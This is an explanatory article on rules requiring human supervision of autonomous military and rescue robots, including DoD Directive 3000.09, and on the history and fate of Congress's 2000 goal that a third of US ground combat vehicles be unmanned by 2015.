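# Rules Requiring Human Supervision of Autonomous Military and Rescue Systems, and the 2001 US Goal for Unmanned Ground Combat Vehicles

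## What it means to supervise an autonomous machine

Armed forces and rescue services own a growing number of unmanned drones, boats and tracked robots. Many need a person at the controls the whole time. Some can navigate, search and, in a few cases, fire with little human input, and governments and safety bodies have written supervision rules for these machines. A supervision rule is a law, policy or standard that requires a person to watch an autonomous system, to be able to take control of it, or both. The best-known one for weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a US policy that dates from 2012 and is usually called Directive 3000.09. Officials have also pushed to field more unmanned machines. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2001, Congress set a goal that a third of operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by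 2015.

"Unmanned" means only that no person is on board. Under remote control, a person elsewhere steers the vehicle or commands each action over a communications link. An autonomous vehicle does some of that work itself. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call a machine autonomous if, once activated, it can carry out the steps toward a goal "without contemporaneous human input". Somebody still gave the machine its task, perhaps hours earlier. Lundgren and Wood also treat autonomy as a property of particular functions more than of whole vehicles. A robot may pick its own way through rubble while a soldier aims its gun, and calling that robot "autonomous" leaves out what most people want to know, which is that a person controls the gun.

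### One robot, run four ways

A fire crew might want a tracked robot the size of a ride-on mower, with a camera on a mast, to look for survivors in a collapsed building.

When a rescue robot is remotely controlled, a firefighter outside watches its video, steers it around each obstacle and judges whether a shape in the dust is a person. If the firefighter puts the controller down, the search stops.

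The crew could instead let the robot drive itself but wait for approval at certain points. It maps the ground floor, marks two warm shapes as possible survivors, and stops at the stairs. The firefighter looks at the picture, decides whether the stairs will hold, and presses a button. In this arrangement, called "human in the loop", the robot does not continue without the person's approval.

With a "human on the loop", the robot climbs the stairs without waiting for the firefighter's approval. The firefighter follows its progress on a screen and intervenes only if something looks wrong, by stopping the robot or taking over the steering.

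Finally, the crew can run the robot unwatched, working with it only before and after the search. The firefighter draws the search area on a map, sets a time limit, sends the robot in and goes to help with the hoses.

Now take off the camera mast and fit a gun. The four arrangements stay the same, but the person's job changes a good deal.

With remote control, a soldier aims the gun and fires each shot over the link. A robot that waits for approval may scan the street, track a vehicle and propose it as a target, which the soldier then selects or declines. In US policy this is a semi-autonomous weapon system, meaning one that engages only the targets or target groups that an operator has selected. After the operator selects a target or group, the robot may time and guide the shots, and work through a whole group, without approval for each one. Under Department of Defense limits, a group can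 be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 article in the online law and security journal Just Security, describes a case where this limit is hard to apply. A brigade sends a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes before, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is uncertain whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one.

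US policy classes a robot that fires unless a soldier stops it as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. Even with a soldier watching the screen, it is still an autonomous weapon system, because that term covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The soldier can monitor the robot and veto an attack, but how useful the veto is depends on how much time there is to use it. If the gun fires two seconds after the software picks a target, the soldier has only those two seconds to stop it.

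When an armed robot runs unsupervised, a person sets its area, time limit and kinds of target, then has no further part in the attack. Such weapons predate the current debate. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds and destroys radar transmitters, arguably meets the US definition of such a weapon, according to Just Security. A newer example is the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025 and Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous.

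Terms like "human in the loop" only roughly match the Pentagon's categories, and people in authority confuse the two. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) complains that Pentagon officials and world leaders keep citing a US requirement for a human in the loop that does not exist.

A machine's hardware also does not show how a person supervises it. The US arms company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out an entire mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But according to Just Security, the company's chief executive described in a 2023 interview an operator who makes the final decision on each target, which puts the person in the loop. The same machine can be in either category depending on how its owners configure it and what orders they give. This makes disputes hard to settle afterward. A 2021 United Nations report described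 the use of a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, against retreating forces in Libya without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, but its manufacturer disputes that.

Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems but not unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are. The search robot with its camera is therefore outside the policy until someone fits the gun. By Lundgren and Wood's reasoning, the armed robot should remain covered even when it is sent out only to look around, because its overseers could switch it from reconnaissance to attack during the mission.

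### Watching, stopping and authorizing

Supervising a machine can mean observing it, being able to intervene, or authorizing its actions beforehand. Rule-writers often combine these duties. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets US policy on AI in national security, uses the single term "controllability" for the ability to monitor a system and to take corrective action. But a person can have one of these abilities without the other. A firefighter watching video that arrives 30 seconds late can observe a robot but can't intervene in time to keep it from falling into a hole in the floor. A safety officer with a stop button and no screen can halt the robot but can't see when it needs to be halted. A commander who signs an order in the evening and goes to sleep has authorized the mission but can't observe it or intervene.

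To observe, the person needs sensors on the machine, a link that carries their data back, and a display that makes the data understandable. Besides raw video, the firefighter has to see which mode the robot is in and what it is about to do, to know whether it is waiting for an answer. For weapons, the Department of Defense requires an interface that shows the system's status and makes clear which actions are the operator's and which are the machine's.

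To intervene, an operator needs a link that carries commands to the machine, a stop command that works in every mode, and enough time to act. Under the US definition of an operator-supervised weapon, operators must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A stop button that takes effect a minute late would fail that test. Stopping the machine is easier than taking control of it, because a soldier who has to steer a robot out of an alley must first work out where it is and what is around it.

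Links fail, often so in a collapsed building or near an enemy jammer. The designer therefore has to choose a safe state, which the machine enters when it loses contact with its operator. The camera robot might halt, or retrace its path to the last place with a signal. Neither is safe everywhere, since a halted robot can block the only corridor. A drone cannot cut its motors in midair, so it has to hover, land or fly home. For the gun, the obvious safe state is to hold fire.

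An earlier version of the US Department of Defense directive prohibited a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform from selecting and engaging targets after losing communications, unless an authorized operator had already selected those targets. The 2023 version no longer states this rule, but it exempts semi-autonomous weapons from a special senior review only if they have no mode in which they are meant to work as autonomous weapons. A robot built to start choosing its own targets when it lost communications would seem not to qualify for that exemption.

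Humans can choose a drone's target even if they later lose contact with it. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens. According to Just Security, the drones carried enough software to adjust their flight and strike after the signal dropped. The operators had authorized the attack, but they could not watch or stop a drone during the last part of its flight.

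Authorizing an action beforehand is the only supervisory duty that doesn't require a communications link during the mission. The person who approves a search or an attack has to be able to predict what the machine will do in conditions nobody has seen yet, so the machine must keep to limits of time and place, and somebody must have tested that it does. The Department of Defense asks for both, and a weapon that cannot stay within its operator's intended limits has to break off the attack or get further input. The statement that a human authorized an attack can be true because a soldier selected the target, because a commander approved the mission, or because senior officials in Washington approved the type of weapon, possibly years before anyone fired it.

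Two common phrases in this field set a general standard without specifying which of these duties satisfy it. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not require manual control of each engagement. The US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the wording was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the setting. Many other states and most campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", which requires people to keep real influence over targets, timing and effects, though Just Security finds that phrase no clearer.

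### Which rules bind, and who can set them aside

A parliament, a general staff or a committee of engineers may require people to supervise a robot. Who makes the rule determines whom it binds and how easily it can be removed. The table covers the United States, roughly from the strongest kind of rule to the weakest.

| Kind of rule | Whom it binds | Who can change it | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|---|
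| Statute | Everyone within its terms, the armed forces included | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Only an official to whom the statute gives that power |
| Treaty | The states that have joined it | Those states, by agreement; one state can usually withdraw | No single official |
| Safety regulation | Operators and makers of the equipment | The agency that wrote it, within limits set by Congress | The agency, case by case, where the regulation allows |
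| Military directive | The department and its personnel | The secretary or deputy secretary of defense, on the president's orders if need be | The official it names |
| Voluntary standard | Nobody, until a contract or another rule adopts it | The body that published it | Nobody needs a waiver |

The order of the top two rows is debatable. US courts give treaties and statutes equal rank and apply the later one when they conflict, but a country that breaks a treaty by following a later statute is still responsible to its treaty partners. Safety regulations matter most to rescue crews. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, writes the rules for civil drones and can waive many of them for an operator who shows that a particular flight will be safe.

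A directive is an internal order. The secretary or deputy secretary uses it to set policy, according to the Department of Defense's *5025 01 Change Summary*, an older guide to the department's paperwork. The Department of War's *DOW Issuances Program* (2026) gives the current procedure for drafting and approving directives. ("Department of War" is a secondary name that the Department of Defense received by executive order in September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains.) The department can rewrite a directive without a vote in Congress. In June 2026 the White House gave it 90 days to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the text every year after that.

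Waiving the directive is even simpler. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review that some autonomous weapons must otherwise pass. According to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, Congress has since required the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason for it, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. This statute requires notification but does not limit the power to grant waivers, so a rule's legal rank shows who can remove it but very little about how much it requires.

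Demanding requirements can also appear in a document with little authority. In 2021 the Pentagon circulated a memo with six tenets for responsible AI, including "real-time monitoring" of the technology. Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, directed a review of how ten military AI projects were applying them. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," Czyz said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), "so it's not a department instruction". Three of the ten officials who answered the survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, but the answers are roughly what one would expect when compliance is not mandatory.

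Voluntary standards can become binding. If a fire department writes an engineering body's test method for emergency stops into a purchase contract, for example, the manufacturer has to meet it. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires designers of autonomous weapons to follow Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's manual of system safety practice.

### Trust, distrust and calibrated trust

Trust in a machine is a person's willingness to rely on it for a task when failure would have consequences. Distrust is an expectation that the machine will fail or mislead, strong enough to make the person hold back from relying on it. A crew unpacking a new robot may feel neither. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the machine is at the task at hand. Suppose the search robot finds 95 of 100 test dummies in clear air and 60 of 100 in smoke. A firefighter with calibrated trust accepts its report that a room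 is empty in clear air, at least when time is short, but sends someone to check in smoke. Accepting both reports unchecked would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without question. Searching every smoke-free room again by hand would lose much of the robot's benefit. The firefighter can calibrate trust this way only if someone has measured both detection rates and the firefighter has learned them.

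## How Congress came to ask for a third of ground combat vehicles to be unmanned

Twelve years before the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, Senator John Warner was pressing it to buy unmanned tanks and bombers. Warner, a Virginia Republican and former Navy secretary, chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, which drafts the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). This yearly law sets defense policy and authorizes spending, but separate appropriations acts provide the money.

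Warner changed the proposal over time. The trade publication Inside Defense reported what looks like the earliest version, in which he told Defense Secretary William Cohen at a hearing that unmanned systems should replace a third of tactical aircraft and a third of ground combat vehicles within 10 years. The report is undated. It mentions the fiscal year 2000 budget, which would put the hearing in early 1999, but early 2000 seems more likely because the headline gives 2010 as the deadline and Warner later said he had begun work on the initiative in January 2000.

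By March 2000 Warner had settled on "deep strike" aircraft, which attack far inside enemy territory, and had set a 2015 deadline for the ground vehicles. An interview in Government Executive's *Senate chairman pushes unmanned warfare* (2000) has the fullest account of his thinking. He doubted that the services could convert the planes and armored vehicles they already had, so he expected them to design new ones. He conceded that the deadlines were "a challenge". He planned to put $200 million to $300 million into the next defense budget for the work and route it through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research.

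### From markup to signature

The committee finished its draft of the bill on May 10. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2000) announced that it had directed the Pentagon to "aggressively develop and field" unmanned combat systems. It set goals for a third of operational deep strike aircraft to be unmanned within 10 years and a third of ground combat vehicles within 15. It also added $246.3 million to speed up development of the technology for "remotely controlled" aircraft and ground combat vehicles, less than a tenth of one percent of the $309.8 billion the bill authorized.

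The provision began to sound stricter almost at once. The sentence on the markup in Nextgov's *Senate beefs up high-tech readiness* (2000) kept "aggressively" but dropped "goals", and stated that a third of all ground combat vehicles "will be unmanned" within 15 years.

The goal was section 217 of S. 2549, the bill that the committee sent to the U.S. Senate. On July 13, the Senate passed the text of S. 2549 by substituting it for the text of the House's bill, H.R. 4205 (Congressional Record, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2001*, 2000). Negotiators from the two chambers then worked out a common version. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Senate and House Complete Conference on National Defense Authorization Bill* (2000), a press release of October 6, put the added money at $146.0 million, about $100 million less than the committee had wanted in May.

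The House approved the final bill by 382 to 31. The Senate followed on October 12 by 90 to 3, according to Voteview's *106th Congress > Senate > Vote 649* (2000). These margins are weak evidence of support for unmanned vehicles, because members who disliked that goal still had plenty of reasons to vote yes, including a pay raise, eight new ships and compensation for sick nuclear weapons workers. The Congressional Record (2000) for October 12 shows that when Warner presented the bill, he spent most of his prepared remarks on health care for military retirees and gave the unmanned vehicles two sentences in a list of other measures.

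The president signed the bill on October 30, 2000. It is the act "for fiscal year 2001" because that fiscal year had begun on October 1. Writers who date the goal to 2001 have usually mistaken the fiscal year for the year the act passed.

### What section 220 asked for

The goal is in section 220 of the U.S. Congress' *Floyd D. Spence National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2001* (2000), Public Law 106-398. Section 220 is in the law's appendix, which prints the text of another bill, H.R. 5408. The main body of the law has only two short sections, and the first enacts the contents of that bill.

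Its opening words hardly changed from the Senate bill, but most of what follows them did.

| | Senate bill, section 217 | Enacted law, section 220 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft goal for 2010 | A third of the armed forces' operational deep strike aircraft | A third of a defined fleet: the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft planned for 2010, plus at least 30 unmanned ones |
| Ground goal for 2015 | A third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles | A third of the vehicles that the Army acquires through its Future Combat System program |
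| Report due January 31, 2001 | On ground vehicle programs | On aircraft and ground vehicle programs |
| Money reserved for joint programs with DARPA | $200 million, for ground vehicles | $100 million, for aircraft and ground vehicles |
| Penalty for missing the goal | None | None |

The most important change was to the ground goal. The Senate bill had no definitions, so readers would probably have taken "operational ground combat vehicles" to mean every tank and armored troop carrier the United States owned. In the enacted version, Congress limited the phrase to vehicles bought through the Future Combat System, an Army program for new equipment that was still being planned and demonstrated. The vehicles were meant for the Army's "objective force", the lighter and faster army that its chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, wanted to build. The goal therefore didn't cover the Army's existing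 tanks or any Marine Corps vehicles.

As a made-up example, suppose that in 2015 the armed forces had 6,000 older combat vehicles and 900 new ones from the Future Combat System. Under the Senate's wording, the goal would be 2,300 unmanned vehicles, a third of the total. Under the enacted wording, it would be 300, a third of the new ones. If the Army bought no vehicles through the program, the enacted goal would not apply to anything.

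The 15-year timetable was also tighter than it looks. In the same act, Congress told the Army to plan for fielding the objective force around 2012, so the first vehicles would have arrived about three years before the deadline for making a third of them unmanned.

The aircraft goal already includes some unmanned aircraft in its definition of the fleet, which consists of the two stealth types plus "at least 30" unmanned aircraft able to get through working enemy air defenses. Thirty unmanned aircraft make up a third of this fleet only if there are no more than 60 piloted stealth aircraft. With 80 piloted aircraft, the Air Force would need 40 unmanned ones. Either way the number is small, and reconnaissance drones would count toward it only if they could also fight and survive over defended territory.

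A cruise missile could not count as one of the 30 aircraft either, because it makes only one trip. Congress required the aircraft to have "unmanned advanced capability", which it defined as the capability of a system that operators can deploy, give a new task, recover and deploy again.

### Unmanned, but with someone at the controls

The goal's first sentence refers to fielding "unmanned, remotely controlled technology". A remotely controlled vehicle still has a human controller, so Congress was asking only for vehicles without crews on board. The Army could have met the goal with soldiers at consoles driving every vehicle and firing every shot.

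Warner described it the same way in a statement of July 14, printed in the Congressional Record's *Unmanned Combat Vehicle Initiative* (2000), saying he wanted a third of each fleet to be "remotely operated". His committee's staff director, Les Brownlee, gave an example involving aircraft, Government Executive reported. One idea was to add a second seat to the F-22 fighter for a person who would control an unmanned plane flying alongside, see the view from it, and fire its weapons.

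The law mentions autonomy once, in its definition of "unmanned advanced capability", which covers systems that are "autonomous, semi-autonomous, or remotely controlled". The Pentagon could therefore spend the reserved money on demonstrating systems with some autonomy as well as remotely controlled ones. ("Semi-autonomous" did not yet have the special meaning that US weapons policy gave it in 2012.) It is less clear whether a fully autonomous combat vehicle would have counted toward the third. The clause for 2015 requires only that the vehicles be unmanned, but the sentence that introduces it specifies remote control. Nobody in 2000 seems to have thought this worth settling, probably because a ground vehicle that could fight on its own was a distant prospect.

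### A goal, a report and some money

Section 220 sets a goal, though people often call it a mandate. The mistake is easy to make because the section begins "It shall be a goal", and drafters use "shall" for commands. The Pentagon would not break the law by missing the goal, and Congress attached no fine, no cut in funds and no duty to explain.

Congress could have strengthened the goal by withholding money for new manned vehicles until the Army produced a plan for unmanned ones, but it didn't. It set similar conditions elsewhere in the same act. Four sections earlier, it barred the Pentagon from spending money on a joint satellite program with Russia until 30 days after the secretary of defense had explained how he would protect American technology. In the section after that, it blocked most purchases of anthrax vaccine until the secretary had sent it a notification and a report.

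Two other parts of section 220 were binding. The first required the secretary of defense to send the congressional defense committees a report by January 31, 2001, three months after the signing. The report had to cover each program that a service was running with DARPA, giving a schedule for the demonstration and the funding it would need. Each service also had to describe its plan for acquiring unmanned combat vehicles, with a detailed estimate of every cost through 2030.

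The Army had to explain how it would move from its plan for the Future Combat System to one "capable of meeting the goal", and how it would revise its agreement with DARPA to include more unmanned technology. The Navy had to produce a plan for an unmanned combat aircraft that could fly from carriers and share as much as possible with the Air Force's. The Air Force had to find the earliest date its own unmanned combat aircraft could enter engineering development and then procurement, and to compare its planned bomber fleet with one that met the 2010 goal.

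These are sensible questions, and for the Army they come fairly close to an order to plan for the goal. But section 220 required only one report, in the first three months of a 15-year goal. No one had to tell Congress in 2005 or 2010 whether the services were on course, so the goal depended heavily on somebody staying interested in it.

The second binding part reserved $100 million of DARPA's authorized funds for the joint programs. In May the committee had added $246.3 million in all, and its bill reserved $200 million for DARPA's joint programs, which leaves $46.3 million. In October the total was $146.0 million and the reserved sum $100 million, which leaves $46.0 million. If the reserved sums were part of the totals, as seems likely, the negotiators halved DARPA's share and barely changed the rest. The Senate's $200 million was for ground vehicles alone, but the final $100 million had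 to pay for aircraft as well, so the money set aside for ground vehicles probably fell by more than half, even though the fraction and date in the goal for them stayed the same.

### Why Warner wanted it

The first reason Warner gave publicly was casualties. In the March interview he put the American dead at almost half a million in the Second World War, over 35,000 in Korea and more than 50,000 in Vietnam. He then turned to Kosovo, where NATO had fought an air war against Yugoslavia the year before with no American combat deaths. Americans, he said, would let soldiers go to war if they wished, "But don't let any of them get hurt." He concluded that the country "will never again permit" its forces to take losses on the old scale, and that high-risk missions should therefore go to unmanned vehicles.

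This is an argument about politics, and Kosovo supports it less directly than it first appears to, because pilots flew the missions in that war. In October Warner himself told the Senate that Americans had flown almost 70 percent of the strike and support missions, at "great personal risk to our aviators". So the war showed that manned aircraft could sometimes win without losing anybody. But it may have changed what voters expected from the next war, and that was Warner's point. He wanted to keep soldiers away from the fighting, and did not claim that machines would make better decisions in combat than soldiers.

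Concern about casualties is also the best documented of Warner's motives, because it recurs in the official papers. The October press release included a promise to use new technology "in a way that minimizes the risk to those deployed in harm's way", and Warner repeated the sentence nearly word for word on the Senate floor. In the markup announcement, he also spoke of applying the lessons of the Kosovo air campaign, and the committee listed the unmanned vehicles first among the measures that did so.

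His second reason was recruitment. He thought young people would join a military that used advanced equipment to learn skills they could later use in civilian jobs. But Warner also said that the military's hardest problem was keeping the people who could repair high-technology weapons and computers, since private employers paid them more. Training more recruits in those skills would give more of them a reason to leave. Warner's answer was that "hopefully some of them will stay in for a full career". The Congressional Record (2000) shows that when he opened the Senate's debate on the bill on June 6, he called retention one of the military's most serious problems, but the remedies he described were better pay, retirement benefits and health care. Recruitment seems to have been a supporting argument for the robots more than the source of the idea.

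Warner also wanted to get the services moving. "Every now and then," he said, somebody like him had to "take out their shotgun and fire it into the heavens". James Schlesinger, defense secretary in the 1970s, had told him that the Air Force resisted stealth aircraft at first simply because the technology came from DARPA. Warner concluded that a new kind of weapon needs a push from outside the service that will use it, which helps to explain why he chose such a conspicuous number and sent the money to DARPA. No one in these documents explains why the fraction was a third.

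### Whether anyone thought it could be done

Warner was optimistic about the technology, and he found people in the Army and in industry who agreed. Paul Hoeper, the assistant secretary in charge of buying the Army's weapons, called the plan "a great idea" and told the interviewer that developing unmanned ground vehicles by 2015 would not be a problem. He also gave the one argument that applied particularly to ground vehicles, which was that much of a tank's weight is armor to protect the people inside. Without them the vehicle can be far lighter, so the Army can get it to a distant war sooner. Shinseki wanted this from the objective force, which may be why Congress tied the goal to the program that would equip that force.

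Hoeper expected trouble later, in learning how to fight with the machines. He compared them to the rifled cannon of the American Civil War. Generals on both sides could have used observers in balloons and the telegraph to direct accurate fire from well behind the lines, but they rolled the guns up to the front as Napoleon had done. He said the Army would probably use unmanned weapons exactly like manned ones at first, until "some bright captain or lieutenant colonel" worked out something better. He was also sure that foot soldiers would never become obsolete, because somebody has to hold the ground after the airplanes have won.

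Philip Condit, Boeing's chief executive, thought unmanned bombers and tanks would be fairly easy to build and test but hard to pay for. The Pentagon was about to buy three new kinds of fighter, and producing unmanned vehicles in quantity at the same time would mean spending at a "phenomenal rate". Condit also asked whether an unmanned vehicle could tell one thing from another as well as a person on the spot, who is "a very adaptable system". This question is closer to the later debate about autonomous weapons than any other doubt people raised in 2000.

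Warner asked Kent Kresa, the chief executive of Northrop Grumman, another large arms maker, for a technical opinion to put before the Senate. Kresa gave the plan "unqualified support", in Warner's words, and Warner had Kresa's magazine article printed in the Congressional Record. Kresa argued that institutions were the real obstacle because their determination had not kept up with what engineers could already do. Unmanned cruise missiles made 72 percent of the strikes in the four days of Operation Desert Fox, the 1998 bombing of Iraq, compared with 6 percent in the first four days of the 1991 Gulf War. Kresa admitted that the two campaigns differed greatly in size. The article also cited calculations that a reusable unmanned plane dropping guided bombs would become cheaper than cruise missiles in fewer than 10 missions.

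Kresa had an obvious interest in the answer, as did Condit, whose company was developing an unmanned combat aircraft. A bigger weakness is that nearly all of Kresa's evidence comes from systems that fly. A cruise missile flies through empty sky to a point chosen beforehand, but a combat vehicle has to cross ditches, mud and rubble, among people who may be friends, enemies or neither, and keep its radio link despite hills and buildings. The article endorses the 2015 goal in a sentence or two and cites no trial of a ground vehicle. The technical case for the ground vehicle goal was weaker than the case for the aircraft goal, and Congress allowed for this only by setting the deadline five years later.

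Some later writers have treated the goal as a gesture. The Military.com article *Senators Love Robots* (2006) recalled that "Nobody expected it to happen, literally." That may be a fair guess about private opinion, and Warner's remark about the shotgun lends it some support. But in 2000 Hoeper said on the record that the Army could develop the vehicles in time, and Kresa called the goals "reasonable aspirations". *Senators Love Robots* also says Warner asked for a third of all military vehicles, air and ground, to be robotic by 2015, which merges the two deadlines and greatly enlarges both fleets. The Congressional Research Service (2006), in a background paper on the Navy's unmanned vehicles, correctly quoted the text as a goal.

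### The preference for unmanned systems

By 2006 Warner's committee was trying a different method. Its version of the defense bill for fiscal year 2007, quoted in *Senators Love Robots*, required the secretary of defense to write a department-wide policy on unmanned systems. The policy had to include a preference for such systems in new acquisition programs. Any program to develop a manned system would need "a certification that an unmanned system is incapable of meeting program requirements". The usual citation for the preference is section 941 of the act Congress passed later that year, but the wording quoted here is from the committee's version.

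A certification rule applies to each program separately. Under section 220, an Army officer could propose a new crewed vehicle and leave others to meet the one-third goal. Under the committee's proposal, the officer's program would first need certification that an unmanned vehicle could not do the job. The proposal had no target fraction or deadline, and it covered ships and aircraft as well as vehicles. But whoever wrote a program's requirements could make the certification a formality by calling for, say, a vehicle that carries nine soldiers into battle, because no unmanned vehicle could meet that requirement.

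## What became of the 2015 goal

The Army did not come close to the one-third goal. The enacted version applied only to vehicles from the Future Combat System (soon renamed Future Combat Systems), which the Pentagon cancelled in 2009, so by 2015 there was no longer a fleet to measure against the goal.

### Future Combat Systems

In 2002 the Army chose Boeing and the engineering company SAIC to manage the program, and it began full development in May 2003. It planned a family of vehicles, drones, sensors and robots that would share one radio network. The crewed vehicles would be much lighter than the tanks they replaced. Planners expected the network to make up for the missing armor by showing soldiers where the enemy was before the enemy found them.

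The plan included eight types of crewed vehicle and three families of ground robot. The Armed Robotic Vehicle, the closest of the robots to a tank without a crew, would have weighed about nine tons and carried a cannon and missiles. The MULE, a smaller six-wheeled machine, had versions for hauling equipment, clearing mines and fighting. The Small Unmanned Ground Vehicle weighed about 30 pounds, and soldiers would send it into buildings and tunnels. Only the Armed Robotic Vehicle and the fighting version of the MULE were combat vehicles in the ordinary sense.

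The Army's own estimate of the program's cost rose from about $92 billion in 2003 to about $160 billion a few years later, and independent estimators in the Pentagon expected more than $200 billion. In 2007 the Army cut the program from 18 kinds of system to 14. It put off the Armed Robotic Vehicle but kept all eight crewed vehicles. The one-third goal was still law at the time, so this choice suggests that the goal had little influence on the Army.

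Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced in April 2009 that he would cancel the crewed vehicles, and the department formally ended the whole program that June. By then the department had spent about $18 billion on it. Gates objected mainly that the designs relied on information instead of armor, when roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan were killing soldiers who had no warning of them. He did not particularly object to the robots, and some of them moved to a smaller successor program, where the armed MULE lasted until 2011.

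The Army therefore never fielded a combat vehicle from Future Combat Systems, crewed or uncrewed, so the enacted goal had no vehicles to apply to.

### Races in the desert

Meanwhile, DARPA was working on autonomous driving, which the Army's robots would need. It offered a $1 million prize for a vehicle that could cross the Mojave Desert by itself, and presented the race, called the Grand Challenge, as a step toward the one-third goal.

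The race took place on March 13, 2004, over a 142-mile course, and no vehicle finished. The vehicle that went farthest, a converted Humvee from Carnegie Mellon University, covered a little over 7 miles before it ran partly off the track on a bend and got stuck.

DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race on October 8, 2005, over 132 miles. Five of the 23 starters finished, four of them within the 10-hour limit. Stanford University's entry, a modified Volkswagen, won in just under seven hours, an average of about 19 miles per hour. The slowest finisher, a large military truck, took nearly 13 hours of driving time. All but one of the 23 vehicles went farther than the best had gone in 2004.

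That is a remarkable improvement for 19 months, but the task was easier than driving in combat. The organizers gave each team a list of route coordinates two hours before the start, so the vehicles had to follow a known track and avoid obstacles. Most of the course was dirt road. Nobody jammed signals or dug ditches to stop the vehicles, and the vehicles did not have to distinguish civilians from soldiers. DARPA staff also supervised each vehicle from a chase truck, with a radio switch that could pause or stop it.

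A third race in 2007 added traffic and city streets, and six vehicles finished. Several of the engineers went on to build self-driving cars, and the races probably benefited civilian driving most.

### Three armed robots in Iraq

The Army did send a few armed ground robots to war before 2015. In 2007 it deployed three, called SWORDS, to Iraq. Each was a bomb-disposal robot, small enough for a few soldiers to lift, with a light machine gun on top. A soldier some way off drove the robot, looked through its cameras and fired the gun by remote control, and the robot made no decisions about targets. This was the kind of "remotely controlled technology" that Congress had described in 2000.

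According to press reports at the time, the three robots never fired their guns in combat. Soldiers kept them mostly in fixed positions, where a gun on a tripod could have done almost everything they did. In 2008 Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground vehicle programs, said that a gun had moved without a command. The Army and the manufacturer later said that such faults had occurred in testing, before the deployment, and that nobody had been hurt. Fahey worried that one serious accident could stop the use of armed robots for a decade or more.

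Three robots are too few to show whether the idea worked. But the Army built the weapon, approved it and sent it to a war, where soldiers found almost no use for it. This suggests that technology was not the only obstacle, because otherwise the soldiers would probably have at least tried to use it.

### How the Pentagon reported on the goal

When SWORDS was deployed, the goal was halfway to its deadline. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032* correctly restated it as a third of the ground combat vehicles in Future Combat Systems, and reported "positive steps" toward both it and the 2010 goal for aircraft. That statement included no figures for vehicles built, ordered or planned. The example that follows it, that Congress had loosened a restriction on starting new drone programs, concerns only aircraft. The aircraft goal was in trouble too, since the Pentagon had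 broken up its joint program for unmanned combat aircraft the year before.

In the same document, the Department of Defense also responded to section 941 of the defense act for fiscal year 2007, which is usually cited for the preference for unmanned systems. The department had told Congress in an interim report that its policies were already "very much aligned with Congressional intent" and that it needed no new ones. It reasoned that its purchasing rules favored advanced technology, which included unmanned systems. It thus treated a general preference for advanced technology as enough to satisfy the specific preference for unmanned systems.

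The budget in the roadmap is more informative than the text. For fiscal years 2007 to 2013 the department planned to spend $24.3 billion on unmanned systems, as follows:

| Type of system | Planned spending, fiscal years 2007–2013 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | $21.6 billion | 89% |
| Ground vehicles | $2.1 billion | 8% |
| Boats and submarines | $0.6 billion | 3% |

Only $849 million of the ground money was for buying robots, rather than developing or running them, and the department scheduled three-quarters of that for the last two years. Development spending would fall from $215 million in 2008 to $20 million in 2013. The department seems to have planned to finish designing ground robots around 2011 and then start buying them, which would have left two or three years before the deadline.

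Four years later the program had ended. The executive summary of the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* (2011) lists seven challenges for the services to work on, including autonomy, communications and training, but sets no target for the unmanned share of any fleet. Officials were telling program managers to treat affordability as at least as important as schedule and performance. They also conceded that unmanned systems still needed "a high degree of human interaction".

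### Counting the fleet in 2015

Most people remember the Senate's original wording, which called for a third of all operational ground combat vehicles to be unmanned. The figures below are rounded estimates for the US Army around 2015, to show what that would have required. They include tanks, Bradley infantry carriers and the wheeled Stryker family, but exclude vehicles in storage, artillery, the old M113 carriers, mine-resistant trucks and everything the Marine Corps owned.

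| Vehicle | In service, about 2015 | A third |
|---|---|---|
| Abrams tank | 2,400 | 800 |
| Bradley | 4,500 | 1,500 |
| Stryker | 3,500 | 1,170 |
| Total | 10,400 | 3,470 |
| Unmanned combat vehicles in service | 0 | |

Inventories differ by hundreds of vehicles, depending on the month and on which specialized versions they include. But an error of 2,000 in the total would change the one-third target by less than 700, and the Army still had no unmanned ground combat vehicles. The nearest candidate was probably the M160, a remotely controlled machine of about six tons that beats the ground with chains to set off mines. It clears a path for combat vehicles and has no weapon.

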